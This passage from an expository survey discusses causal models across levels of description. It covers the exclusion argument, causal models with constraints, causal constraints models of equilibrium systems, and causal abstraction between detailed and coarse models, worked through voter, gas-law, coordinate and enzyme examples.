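| Also any base that M does not make irrelevant | M can cause E | M is idle |
| Also any base that influences E | M is idle, if P → E is assumed | M is idle |

The compromise gives sensible answers in some familiar cases. Total cholesterol doesn't make LDL and HDL irrelevant to heart disease, so the modeller has to include them. Jade can be either jadeite or nephrite, and a chemist who wants to know whether a piece will scratch steel needs to know which mineral it is. But an economist who studies the price of jewellery can ignore the difference if buyers and sellers don't know about it. The compromise also works for the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch wide, which fits through a square hole one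 inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across, whatever the arrangement of its particles.

But the compromise is so strict that it could rule out many of the causal claims made in social science. Economists generally hold that productivity affects growth. Productivity depends on the hours people work and the value of what they produce, and those details probably make some further difference to growth. The modeller would then have to include them, and the model would have no arrow from productivity to growth. In the example of Anna's arm, a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point between states 1 and 2 would be enough to make her decision idle. Stern and Eva suggest treating this as a matter of degree, so that leaving out the base is worse the more difference it makes, but they don't develop a measure.

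They leave open which rule is right. They argue that non-reductive physicalism does not by itself imply that mental states have no effects, because a physicalist can consistently adopt either of the more permissive rules. *Bayesian Networks and Causal Ecumenism* likewise argues that causal graphs are compatible with causes at several levels, and rejects Gebharter's argument to the contrary. Whether M makes P irrelevant to a particular effect is an empirical question, and experiments can help answer it by comparing different brain states that correspond to the same decision.

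### If the brain state fixes only probabilities

In a later paper with Sekatskaya, Gebharter (2024) proposes another way out, which is to weaken supervenience by making it probabilistic. Suppose Anna decides to raise her arm 99% of the time when P is in state 1. M can then vary while P stays in state 1, and we can ask whether her arm rises more often when she decides to raise it. If it does, M is relevant to E even given P, and minimality no longer forbids an arrow between M and E.

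*Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (Zhang 2026, preprint) gives a general form of this relation. Each lower-level state fixes a probability distribution over higher-level states, and ordinary supervenience is the special case in which one higher-level state has a probability of 1. Zhang requires the remaining variation to be real and not just due to our ignorance. If P is only a rough description of Anna's brain, a complete description might still fix her decision, and the exclusion argument would apply again with the complete description in place of P. But if the variation is real, two people with exactly the same brain state can make different decisions, which violates the principle that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Many non-reductive physicalists wanted to keep that principle.

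Zhang's main argument concerns explanation rather than causation. A lower-level account makes a higher-level explanation redundant only if it can replace that explanation without loss. For example, economists may want to know how a higher minimum wage would change the spread of wages across a country. Explaining each worker's current pay separately would not answer that question, even if every explanation were correct. To answer it, a lower-level model would have to predict how the whole distribution changes under different minimum wages. Kim could accept this without giving up his conclusion about causes, since Zhang doesn't claim that higher-level conditions have any causal power beyond that of their lower-level bases.

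## Two coordinate systems and a gas law: constraints added to the model

Woodward argued informally that an experimenter who changes Anna's decision need not hold her brain state fixed. Beckers and colleagues say that their models with constraints in many ways formalize his suggestions.

A causal model with constraints has three parts: the variables with their ranges, the structural equations, and a set of permitted joint settings. The constraint that defines the permitted settings can be an equation, such as "the total is the sum of the parts", or a looser relation, such as "X is at most Y" or "X and Y have the same sign". A variable inside the model may lack an equation. A solution is a permitted setting that satisfies all the equations. In a standard model without cycles, each set of background inputs gives exactly one solution, but in a model with constraints it may give several or none.

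### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Two researchers study heatstroke in vulnerable people. One records the temperature in Celsius (TC) and the other in Fahrenheit (TF). Beckers and colleagues merge the two models. In the merged model, a background input U sets the Celsius temperature, so TC = U, and a patient gets heatstroke if TC is at least 40. TF has no equation because the constraint TF = 1.8 × TC + 32 determines it. For example, if U is 35, then TC is 35 and TF is 95.

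| Intervention | Disconnected | TC | TF | Heatstroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 35 | 95 | no |
| do(TC = 40) | nothing | 40 | 104 | yes |
| do(TF = 104) | nothing | no solution | no solution | no solution |
| do(TF = 104) | TC | 40 | 104 | yes |

Setting TF to 104 leaves the equation TC = U in place, so TC stays at 35, but the constraint rules out 35°C with 104°F. The new operation, written disc(TC), deletes the equation for TC without replacing it. The constraint alone then fixes TC at 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

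The Celsius variable, TC, has to be disconnected only because the modeller gave the equation to TC rather than TF. If TF had the equation and TC had none, do(TC = 40) would be the intervention with no solution.

Disconnection also makes do(S = 2) solvable in the model of two coins and their sum. The coins X and Y each have an equation, S has none, and the constraint is S = X + Y. After a toss of two tails, do(S = 2) has no solution unless the modeller disconnects both coins, in which case both show heads. With both disconnected, do(S = 1) has two solutions, because either coin could be the one showing heads.

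### Claims about impossible interventions

Beckers and colleagues write [do(TF = 104)] φ to mean that the statement φ holds in every solution after the intervention. If there are no solutions, this claim is vacuously true for every φ. So when U is 35 and TC is still connected, it is true both that setting 104°F gives the patient heatstroke and that it doesn't.

A second form, ⟨do(TF = 104)⟩ φ, means that φ holds in at least one solution. Both claims about heatstroke are false in this form, so a careful modeller checks that a solution exists before relying on the first form. But this check doesn't distinguish an impossible intervention from a modelling mistake. Placing a point at x = 3, y = 4 and a distance of 10 from the origin has no solution because it is impossible. Setting the temperature to 104°F, which a heater can do, has no solution only because the modeller forgot to disconnect a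 variable.

Forgetting to disconnect a variable is more dangerous when the background inputs have probabilities. If both coins stay connected, do(S = 1) has a solution only for tosses that already produced one head. A modeller who ignored the other tosses and computed probabilities from the rest would get the distribution conditional on observing S = 1, and would mislabel it as the effect of an intervention.

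### Three ways to move a point

A point at x = 3, y = 4 has a distance R = 5 from the origin and an angle θ of about 53.1° above the horizontal axis. In the model of Beckers and colleagues, each of these four variables has an equation that keeps it at its previous value, and the constraints are the usual formulas linking Cartesian and polar coordinates. The model covers only points with positive x and y.

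If somebody sets X to 4 without disconnecting anything, the other three variables keep their values, which is impossible. The modeller has to disconnect two of them, and the choice of which two determines how the point moves.

| Disconnected | How the point moves | X | Y | R | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and θ | sideways | 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 45° |
| Y and R | outwards along its ray | 4 | 5.33 | 6.67 | 53.1° |
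| Y and θ | around the origin | 4 | 3 | 5 | 36.9° |

Two numbers locate a point in the plane. The intervention sets one of them, so exactly one other coordinate has to keep its old value. If the modeller disconnects only R, the old values of Y and θ can't both hold when X = 4. If the modeller disconnects Y, R and θ together, the point can be anywhere on the vertical line at x = 4. Keeping R fixed also limits the values X can take. Rotation can't bring X to 6, because the point stays at a distance of 5 from the origin.

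This improves on do(X = 4), which does not specify how the point moves. However, the modeller can hold fixed only variables that are in the model. To describe a point sliding diagonally so that X + Y stays the same, the modeller would first have to add X + Y as a fifth variable with its own equation.

The cholesterol model works the same way. Beckers and colleagues include a third kind of cholesterol, very low-density lipoprotein (VLDL), alongside HDL and LDL. Diet affects all three. VLDL raises triglycerides, another fat in the blood. Plaque in the arteries increases with LDL and triglycerides and decreases with HDL. Total cholesterol has no equation but is constrained to equal HDL + LDL + VLDL.

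Suppose HDL is 50, LDL is 120 and the third level is 30, for a total of 200, and somebody sets the total to 220. Disconnecting LDL raises it to 140 and adds plaque, while disconnecting HDL raises it to 70 and reduces plaque. Disconnecting all three allows any levels that add up to 220, so the intervention is an ambiguous manipulation.

Keeping the parts and the total in one model is useful in practice because LDL and VLDL are hard to measure directly, so laboratories infer VLDL from triglycerides and then estimate LDL from VLDL, HDL and total cholesterol.

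### The logic of disconnection

Beckers and colleagues also give rules for reasoning about these models. The rule for disconnection is

[disc(X), do(Y = y)] φ ⇔ ⋀ₓ [do(X = x, Y = y)] φ

where ⋀ₓ means that the claim after it holds for every value x in the range of X. In words, φ holds after we disconnect X and set Y if and only if it holds whichever value we give to X while setting Y.

Let φ be "the patient has heatstroke", X be TC, and Y = y be TF = 104. On the right-hand side, we set TF to 104 together with TC = 0, TC = 1 and so on. Only TC = 40 has a solution, and in that solution the patient has heatstroke. For every other value of TC, the claim is vacuously true. The rule therefore gives the right answer because the convention that can mislead the modeller, that impossible interventions make every claim true, leaves TC = 40 as the only value that can affect the result.

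The rule also shows that disconnection adds no expressive power when every variable has finitely many values. We can replace any claim about disconnecting a variable with a longer claim about setting it. Disconnection is still useful shorthand, because the modeller doesn't have to try every Celsius temperature to find the one that matches 104°F.

One standard axiom had to change. In a standard model, if an intervention sets every variable except one, there is exactly one solution. Constraints can break this in two ways. If we set TF to 104 and heatstroke to "yes", TC still equals U, so there may be no solution. If X has no equation and the only constraint is that X is at most Y, setting Y leaves many possible values for X. Beckers and colleagues replace the old axiom with two weaker ones:

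- If some setting of all the other variables leaves X with more than one possible value, then X has no equation. Under any other setting, it can take every value that the constraints permit.
- If the constraints permit every value of X for a given setting of all the other variables, then that setting has at least one solution.

Their main theorem is that the resulting axioms are sound and complete. Every claim provable from them is true in all causal models with constraints, and every claim true in all such models is provable from them. The theorem requires finitely many variables with finitely many values each, so it does not cover temperatures and coordinates that vary continuously. It also concerns what follows from constraints in general, so a modeller cannot use the axioms to detect a wrong constraint.

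### Joining a detailed model to a coarse one

Constraints can also link two models of the same system. Beckers and colleagues start with a detailed model, a coarse model, and a function that translates each setting of the detailed variables into a setting of the coarse ones. They combine the variables and equations of both in one model and permit only the settings in which the coarse variables have the values that the function gives for the detailed ones.

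For example, take the ten-position dial that lights a lamp in its top five positions. The detailed model contains the position, and the coarse model records only whether the dial is high or low. Each model has its own variable for the lamp, and the constraint makes these two variables agree. Suppose the dial is at position 3. To set the coarse variable to "high", the modeller has to disconnect the position, which can then be anything from 6 to 10. The lamp is lit in all five cases, so the intervention is ambiguous about the dial's position but not about the lamp.

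Setting the position to 7 also requires disconnecting the coarse variable from its own equation, which still gives "low". The modeller therefore has to keep track of both levels even when intervening only on the detailed one.

A bad translation can produce a wrong answer instead of an error. Suppose the lamp is dark at positions 9 and 10, but the coarse model still has it lit whenever the dial is high. Setting the dial to "high" has solutions only at positions 6, 7 and 8, since the two lamp variables disagree at 9 and 10. The joint model then implies that turning the dial to "high" always lights the lamp. The modeller can discover the mistake by setting the position to 9 and disconnecting the coarse dial variable, because this harmless action has no solution.

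Most coarse models match the detailed ones only roughly. Beckers and colleagues suggest accepting any setting within a certain distance of a permitted one, but leave the details to future work.

### Chemical reactions at equilibrium

Blom, Bongers and Mooij also arrived at constraints in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018), but started from systems that change over time until they settle. They ask what an experimenter will find after holding some of the variables constant. Their causal constraints models replace structural equations with a list of constraints. Each constraint has an activation set, which lists the combinations of variables that an experimenter can set while the constraint still applies.

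In a market, for example, the constraint "supply equals demand" applies when nobody intervenes and when somebody sets supply, demand or both, but it stops applying when somebody fixes the price. A structural equation is the special case of a constraint that stops applying exactly when somebody sets the variable it determines.

The main example is a chemical reaction. An enzyme (E) binds to a substrate (S) and forms a complex (C). The complex either falls apart again or releases a product (P) and frees the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate, and product drains away. With the rates that Blom and colleagues use in their simulation, the concentrations stop changing when these equations hold:

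- Substrate: 0.4 + 0.3 × C = S × E
- Enzyme: 1.4 × C = S × E
- Complex: S × E = 1.4 × C
- Product: 1.1 × C = 0.5 × P

The equations for the enzyme and the complex are the same, because every enzyme molecule that leaves the free pool enters a complex. That leaves three different equations for four unknowns. They give C = 0.36, P = 0.8 and S × E = 0.51, but they don't determine S and E separately. To find them, we also need the total amount of enzyme, free and bound, which the reaction never changes. If the total is 1, then E settles at 0.64 and S at 0.8.

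Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of these four variables gives the right equilibrium for every intervention. If an experimenter holds E, C and P fixed, the substrate settles at (0.4 + 0.3 × C)/E, whatever the starting concentrations. A structural causal model that predicts this result must have that formula as its equation for S. Holding the other sets of three variables fixed determines the equations for E, C and P in the same way, which gives the four equations above. Each variable can have only one equation, so the model cannot include a fifth equation for the total amount of enzyme.

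A causal constraints model can include it. It starts from the same four equations, each of which switches off when somebody sets its variable. It then adds two more constraints:

- E + C keeps its starting value, unless somebody sets E or C.
- S − E keeps its starting value if somebody holds C at its natural level of 0.36 and leaves S and E alone.

The table gives the equilibrium levels for two different starting amounts of enzyme.

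| Held fixed | Total enzyme 1 at the start | Total enzyme 2 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | S = 0.80, P = 0.80 | S = 0.31, P = 0.80 |
| substrate at 1.6 | S = 1.60, P = 1.17 | S = 1.60, P = 2.35 |
| free enzyme at 1 | S = 0.51, P = 0.80 | S = 0.51, P = 0.80 |

The starting amount of enzyme affects the final level of product only when an intervention fixes the substrate. It affects the substrate unless an intervention fixes the free enzyme.

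If an experimenter holds the complex at any level other than 0.36, the system never settles. For example, at 0.5, S − E falls without limit, by 0.15 per unit of time, so free enzyme accumulates. The model correctly has no solution here, but "no solution" now covers both an experiment that somebody could run and settings that contradict each other.

The theorem also depends on an experimenter being able to hold the complex fixed. Blom and colleagues show that if nobody can intervene on the complex, an ordinary cyclic structural causal model represents the other three variables correctly. A biochemist who can add only substrate, enzyme or product therefore doesn't need the new framework for this reaction.

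Blom and colleagues also prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system whose starting conditions and interventions determine a unique course over time. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each constraint in the proof simply states the equilibrium that results from holding a particular set of variables fixed. The proof needs one constraint for every set that somebody might hold fixed, so four variables would need 16.

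A more useful theorem concerns models built, like the enzyme model, from rate equations and conserved quantities. If these constraints never allow more than one solution, and the system always settles when it has an equilibrium, the model gives the right result for every intervention. A standard predator-prey system can fail the second condition, because its populations rise and fall forever around a possible equilibrium. Blom and colleagues add constraints for this case, so that the model has a solution only if the populations start at the equilibrium.

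### Heating a gas

For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, pressure times volume is proportional to absolute temperature (PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant). If 25 litres of gas at 1 atmosphere and 300 kelvin is heated to 360 kelvin in a rigid container, the pressure rises to 1.2 atmospheres. If the gas is instead heated under a piston that moves freely against the outside air, the pressure stays at 1 atmosphere and the volume grows to 30 litres. The same law determines the pressure in the first case and the volume in the second.

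A structural causal model has to use the gas law as the equation for a particular variable. Blom and colleagues consider a rigid container with pressure and temperature as the variables. Since an experimenter could set either one, the model needs the law twice, once solved for pressure and once for temperature. But it also allows the experimenter to set the pressure to 2 atmospheres and the temperature to 300 kelvin in the same 25 litres, which violates the law. In a causal constraints model, the law appears once and stays active under every intervention, so the model has no solution for this combination.

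Their example doesn't include the piston, but we can add it. With volume as a third variable, the model of the rigid container needs the further constraint V = 25, which is active unless somebody sets the volume. The model of the piston instead has the constraint P = 1, which is active unless somebody sets the pressure. Setting the temperature to 360 kelvin then gives the right result in each model.

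In the framework of Beckers and colleagues, one model can cover both containers. Pressure, volume and temperature each have an equation that keeps the variable at its starting value, and the gas law is the constraint. The container becomes part of the intervention: heating the gas with pressure disconnected from its equation describes the rigid container, and heating it with volume disconnected describes the piston. If the modeller disconnects both, any pressure and volume whose product is 30 satisfy the constraint.

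### When the modeller has to choose

Both frameworks require the modeller to decide which variable adjusts, but at different times. An activation set settles this when the modeller builds the model, and it depends only on which variables someone sets. This is enough for the two temperature scales. If the constraint TC = U switches off whenever someone sets either scale, setting 104°F gives 40°C without any disconnection.

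A causal constraints model is less convenient for the moving point, because sliding the point sideways, sliding it along its ray and rotating it around the origin all set the same variable, X. The model could distinguish these movements by also setting Y, θ or R, respectively, to its present value. The modeller would then have to know that value, and a single intervention could not describe rotating many points that start at different distances from the origin.

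The same problem arises in Blom and colleagues' model of a salad dressing, which includes the amounts of oil and vinegar and a law, which always holds, defining each ingredient's share of the whole. Suppose the dressing contains 30 millilitres of oil and 10 of vinegar, and a cook wants the share of oil to be 80%. The cook could add 10 millilitres of oil or remove 2.5 millilitres of vinegar. In their example, the two amounts have no constraints of their own, so the model allows both options. If each amount had its own constraint, an activation set would have to specify in advance which of the two constraints to switch off when the cook sets the share.

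Activation sets let a constraint hold under some interventions and not others, which permanent constraints can't do. For example, supply and demand differ when a government fixes the price, so "supply equals demand" can't be a restriction on all permitted settings. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the other framework's constraints are more general in this respect, and leave the exact relationship between the two approaches open.

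*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) proposes making the choice part of the notation. It calls a law such as PV = nRT a "causal zero", meaning a constraint without a causal direction. For every intervention on the law, the modeller must name a driver, the variable being set, and a target, the variable that the law then determines. When a rigid container is heated, temperature is the driver and pressure is the target. The law becomes the structural equation P = nRT/V, with arrows from temperature and volume to pressure. This gives an ordinary causal graph unless the new arrows create a cycle, as they would if the container could stretch and the graph already had an arrow from pressure to volume.

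Kalinin presents this as a refinement of causal constraints models, in which an activation set shows whether a law applies but not which variable it determines. This understates what the older framework can do, because once the model includes V = 25, solving it already gives a pressure of 1.2 atmospheres. For the gas, naming pressure as the target also gives the same result as disconnecting it. The proposal's contribution is the arrows. Kalinin acknowledges that he "formalized" the proposal with the AI model Fable 5, and his single-author preprint only sketches the proof of its main theorem.

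Kalinin also discusses Pearl's objection that equilibrium relations such as supply and demand need no new kind of object. On this view, the modeller should describe the system in more detail until every relation has a direction. Kalinin accepts this for the gas. If somebody suddenly heats a rigid container, the pressure takes a moment to reach nRT/V, and a model of that process has an arrow from temperature to pressure. The gas law describes the equilibrium at the end of the process.

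Pearl's answer works less well for definitions. The Fahrenheit temperature doesn't lag behind the Celsius one, and no finer description of the weather will reveal a process that connects them. Kalinin's classification allows for this by including definitions and accounting identities as constraints that need not have any underlying dynamics. Blom and colleagues treat the gas law and the shares of oil and vinegar alike, as laws that hold under every intervention. This is harmless for a gas that has settled, but pressure measurements taken during heating could violate the gas law, whereas the shares of oil and vinegar always add up to one.

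### Independence without arrows

Garrabrant and colleagues have two objections to both constraint frameworks. The first is that the frameworks add constraints to a fixed list of variables, when we may want to ask about any function of those variables. A modeller can add derived variables such as a sum or a share by hand, with a constraint for each, but adding all of them is impractical. Even the four outcomes of two coin flips can be grouped in 15 ways, each of which defines a derived variable.

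Their second objection is that neither framework has a rule like d-separation for reading off independences. Blom and colleagues call it a disadvantage that their models lack the graphical interpretation of structural causal models. We can still assign probabilities to the background inputs, solve the model and check the resulting table for independences. But this covers one set of probabilities at a time, whereas d-separation identifies the independences that hold for all of them.

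The two coins show why the gap is hard to fill. In a model with the constraint S = X + Y, the equation for Z, the noisy reading, can use either the sum or the coins, because the two versions agree on every permitted setting and therefore after every intervention. Beckers and colleagues make the same observation about weight in pounds and in kilograms. But d-separation depends on where the arrows are, and the model no longer determines whether the arrows into Z come from S or from X and Y.

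Kalinin's method restores the arrows once someone names a driver and a target, but ordinary d-separation still misses some independences. If the rigid container has a gauge that reads the pressure with some error, the reading is independent of the pressure given the temperature and the volume. D-separation misses this, just as it missed the independence between the sum and its noisy reading given the coins. Kalinin lists a separation rule for models in which the law has no direction yet as an open problem.

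## Voters and groups of voters: a separate model for each level

Adding constraints lets a sum and its parts appear in one model, but the modeller has to specify which other variables change whenever an intervention sets one of them. Another approach is to keep the parts in a detailed model, put the sum in a second, coarser model, and check that interventions have matching effects in both. A causal abstraction is a map between two models that match in this way. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the idea with an election in which 99 voters belong to three groups. A smaller election, with four voters in two groups, is enough to show how the approach works.

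### Two routes to one prediction

Voters 1 and 2 are homeowners, and voters 3 and 4 are tenants. A campaign in favour of a proposition can air one advertisement aimed at homeowners (A₁) and another aimed at tenants (A₂). Each voter has a level of reluctance, a background input that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Voters vote yes if their reluctance is below 0.5, or below 0.8 if the campaign airs the advertisement for their group. The proposition passes if at least three voters vote yes.

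The detailed model has a variable for each vote, X₁ to X₄, together with the two advertisements and the announced result, T. The coarse model keeps the advertisements and the result but replaces the votes with two group totals, G₁ = X₁ + X₂ and G₂ = X₃ + X₄. Each total has these probabilities:

| Advertisement for the group | No yes votes | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| on | 4% | 32% | 64% |

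Rubenstein and colleagues give a definition of when such a coarse model is right in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. What they call an exact transformation needs two maps and one condition:

- τ (tau) translates every state of the detailed variables into a state of the coarse ones.
- ω (omega) translates every permitted intervention on the detailed model into one on the coarse model, and leaves no permitted coarse intervention without a detailed counterpart.
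- For every permitted intervention i, intervening and then aggregating gives the same distribution as aggregating and then intervening. In symbols, τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i)).

Suppose the campaign airs only the advertisement for homeowners. In the detailed model, both homeowners and at least one tenant vote yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48. Exactly one homeowner and both tenants vote yes with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.08. The proposition therefore passes with probability 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. The coarse model gives the same probability, 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.56. The two models also agree on every other combination of totals and results, and they agree for the other choices of advertisement.

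ω must also preserve order. If one intervention adds a further setting to another, their translations have to be related in the same way. Suppose voter 1 always votes yes. Making voter 2 vote no then has the same effect on the total as do(G₁ = 1), and making both vote no has the same effect as do(G₁ = 0). All the distributions could match, but the models would disagree about how interventions combine. In the detailed model, we can bribe voter 2 first and voter 1 later. In the coarse model, the second step would have to undo the first.

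### One voter with a veto

Suppose someone can also bribe a whole group. Making voter 1 vote yes and voter 2 vote no translates into do(G₁ = 1), and so does the reverse. With both advertisements off, the proposition then passes only if both tenants vote yes, which happens 25% of the time whichever homeowner votes yes. The coarse model also gives 25%, because the result depends on the votes only through the group totals.

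This no longer holds if we change one equation so that the proposition passes only when at least three people, including voter 1, vote yes.

| Votes set for voters 1 and 2 | Translation | Passes, three votes needed | Passes, with the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | do(G₁ = 1) | 25% | 25% |
| no, yes | do(G₁ = 1) | 25% | 0% |

With the veto, the coarse model would have to give two different answers for the same intervention, as it would for total cholesterol.

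But if the campaign can only air advertisements, a coarse model can still account for the veto. It needs a background coin flip that decides, when the homeowners split, whether voter 1 was the one who said yes. With the homeowners' advertisement on and the other off, the chance of passing is then 0.48 + 0.08/2, or 52%, in both models. Whether a coarse model is right therefore depends on which interventions are permitted as well as on the equations. Rubenstein and colleagues say that their own examples would also all fail if more interventions were allowed.

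One of those examples concerns averages. Suppose an extra £1,000 spent on a first advertisement brings three votes in the north and one in the south, while the same sum spent on a second brings two in each. Both advertisements bring four votes per £1,000, so the average vote per region depends only on the average spending per advertisement, and rises by four for each extra £1,000 of that average. (The formula Rubenstein and colleagues print would give two, because it omits the number of advertisements. Beckers and Halpern restate it correctly.) If the second advertisement brought only one vote in the south, moving money between the two would change the average vote without changing average spending, and the transformation would fail.

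### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too easy to find, and propose four successively stricter notions.

| Notion | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two routes agree for one distribution of the background inputs |
| Uniform transformation | Whatever the distribution of the detailed inputs, some distribution of the coarse inputs makes the routes agree |
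| τ-abstraction | τ alone determines how interventions translate, and every coarse state is the translation of some detailed state |
| Strong τ-abstraction | Every intervention on the coarse variables has a detailed counterpart, and every detailed intervention that has a translation is permitted |
| Constructive τ-abstraction | Each coarse variable summarises its own separate cluster of detailed variables |

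To see why the distribution matters, suppose that voters 1 and 2 are a couple who always vote the same way. Three yes votes must then include voter 1's, so the veto never makes a difference. If the campaign can only air advertisements, the original coarse model, which omits the veto, is an exact transformation of the election with the veto. It is not a uniform transformation, because it gives the wrong result once the couple can disagree. Beckers and Halpern prove that a uniform transformation exists exactly when some map from the detailed background inputs to the coarse ones makes the two routes agree case by case. Xia and Bareinboim regard this map as the major constraint that the stricter notions add.

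Beckers and Halpern's argument for uniformity uses a more extreme case, in which two unrelated models, such as one of an election and one of the weather, are each certain to be in one particular state and no interventions are allowed. If τ sends every state of the first model to the actual state of the second, the second is an exact transformation of the first, and the same works in reverse. They say that neither is a uniform transformation of the other, but this seems to be a mistake, because τ sends every state to the same state, so changing the distribution of the detailed inputs makes no difference. The requirement that τ reach every coarse state, which they add at the next step, does rule the case out.

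The next step also removes the freedom to choose ω. Suppose that in one model the second of two coins copies the first, and in another the coins are independent. If the only permitted interventions set the first coin in the copying model and set both coins to the same value in the independent model, the two models always give the same results. But τ leaves the coins unchanged, while ω turns "set the first coin" into "set both". Xia and Bareinboim likewise describe a coarse model that is still an exact transformation despite losing one of its causal relations.

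In a τ-abstraction, the modeller instead lists every detailed state compatible with an intervention and translates each one into a coarse state. If the resulting states are exactly those in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the intervention translates into setting those variables to those values. Making voter 1 say yes and voter 2 say no leaves exactly the coarse states in which G₁ is 1, so it translates into do(G₁ = 1). Making voter 1 say yes and leaving voter 2 alone allows G₁ to be 1 or 2. No setting of G₁ corresponds to that, so the intervention has no translation, and the coarse model cannot predict its effect.

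Strong abstraction again requires independent fixability. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, with one coarse variable counting the black pixels in the upper half and another counting those in the left half. The halves overlap in a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, for example, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. Because no intervention on the pixels corresponds to setting one count and leaving the other alone, this is not a strong abstraction. It is still a τ-abstraction, in which an experimenter sets both counts together. A single count for the two halves combined would give a strong abstraction.

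An abstraction can also fail to be strong because an intervention on the detailed variables translates into no intervention on the coarse ones. For example, the detailed variables might be an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse variables its kinetic and potential energy. Any positive mass is compatible with every pair of energies, given a suitable velocity and height, so setting the mass translates into no intervention on the energies. Yet doubling the mass doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern avoid the problem by permitting only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

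The election without the veto is a constructive abstraction. X₁ and X₂ form one cluster, X₃ and X₄ form another, and each remaining variable is a cluster of its own. The definition also allows variables that belong to no cluster, which the coarse model omits. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common in practice, and note that all three applications in the 2017 paper are constructive: dropping variables, averaging them, and replacing a process over time with its equilibrium.

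### Claims that cross the levels

Keeping the levels apart prevents the impossible settings of the earlier examples, because no model contains both the homeowners' votes and their total. But this works only when the related variables are in different models. In the original version of the election, the detailed model includes both the 99 individual votes and the total in favour, and Beckers and Halpern include interventions on that total among those that have a translation. Setting all 99 votes to "no" and the total to 99 makes sense only if the total is an announced figure that somebody could falsify.

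The separation also makes some ordinary claims hard to state. Suppose the tenants vote second, after hearing how many homeowners voted yes but not which ones. The homeowners' total then affects voter 3's choice, and given that total, voter 3's choice is independent of voter 1's. The detailed model has arrows from X₁ and X₂ to X₃ but no variable for the total, so we can't state either fact in it. We can't state them in the coarse model either, because it has the total but no variables for individual votes.

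One reply is that we don't need such claims. Rubenstein and colleagues argue that when a transformation is exact, the coarse model is enough for reasoning about interventions on the coarse variables. We can then treat those variables as causal entities, not just as functions of the real causes. On this view, Anna's brain state moves her arm in a detailed model, her decision moves it in a coarse one, and the two don't compete in any model. But the models have to agree exactly. If two brain states that amount to the same decision give even slightly different chances of movement, no coarse model with only the decision matches both. This requirement is as strict as the compromise that Stern and Eva described.

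Another reply is to translate the claim. A cluster may have a single member, so a modeller can merge the homeowners and leave the tenants separate. This gives a model with G₁, X₃ and X₄, and an arrow from G₁, the homeowners' total, to each tenant. The model lacks X₁, so it still can't represent the independence of X₃ from X₁ given G₁. But the independence follows because the model is an abstraction of the detailed one, which requires that swapping which homeowner said yes leaves the tenants' votes unchanged.

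This translation works, but it requires a new model for each kind of mixed claim, and there is no counterpart of d-separation for reading off independences between variables in different models. Beckers and Halpern themselves write that it seems useful to think of an event in a detailed model as causing an event in a coarse one, but they leave this for future work. Beckers and colleagues later joined the two levels with a constraint, which again makes it necessary to disconnect variables. Factored space models instead use one model for all levels.

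### General accounts from 2025 and 2026

Two recent works restate causal abstraction in more general mathematics and keep the levels separate. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) uses category theory, the study of structures and the maps that preserve them. It treats an abstraction as a natural transformation, a family of maps that give the same result whether they are applied before or after a mechanism acts. The maps must also preserve the way variables combine side by side, so each coarse variable must have its own cluster, which makes the abstraction constructive.

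Relaxing that condition allows strong abstractions in which the clusters don't correspond to the coarse variables, and the paper gives examples. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. The examples refute the conjecture without such conditions, but a qualified version may still be true, since Beckers and Halpern never specified the conditions.

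*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also revises the definitions. Its exact transformation is closer to a τ-abstraction than to the 2017 exact transformation. It no longer requires the translation of interventions to preserve order, and it applies to most types of causal model, provided no variable is treated as fundamentally hidden.

*Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger et al., 2025) applies the theory to neural networks, with the network as the detailed model and a simple algorithm as the coarse one. In a common test, called an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. Even a perfect score doesn't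 establish that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, because the test compares only the outputs, and the algorithm may be wrong about the steps in between.

### A test on simulated systems

When a coarse model is only approximately right, researchers need a measure of how wrong it is. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty candidate measures on ten systems with agreed coarse descriptions. The systems include simulated gas particles, described by a gas law; individual predators and prey, described by the standard equations for their numbers; and the simulated transistors of the 6502, an early microprocessor, described by its logic gates or instructions. For each system, they also made wrong versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions in which the description holds.

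Some of the candidate measures compare only the two models' outputs. Others compare how the outputs respond to inputs, what information the internal states carry, or what happens under interventions. Méloux and colleagues scaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and required a good measure to give at most 0.10 to a correct abstraction and at least 0.15 to a wrong one. The measures based on causal abstraction were best at separating correct abstractions from wrong ones and applied to the most systems.

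Méloux and colleagues propose their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It samples interventions at random, translates them between the levels, and averages the difference between the coarse model's prediction and the detailed model's aggregated result. It also perturbs the variables that the coarse model leaves out. If this changes the result, those variables are relevant. They call this check a test of faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of causal graphs.

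The measures were then tested on six pairs of small models. Each pair has a correct and a wrong version that are hard or impossible to tell apart without the right intervention. In one pair, the detailed model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The wrong coarse model has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3, so it always gives the right z for a given x. Setting m to 6 reveals the error, because z is then 9 in the detailed model and 7 in the coarse one. A measure counted as detecting a fault if its scores for the two versions differed significantly over 100 runs.

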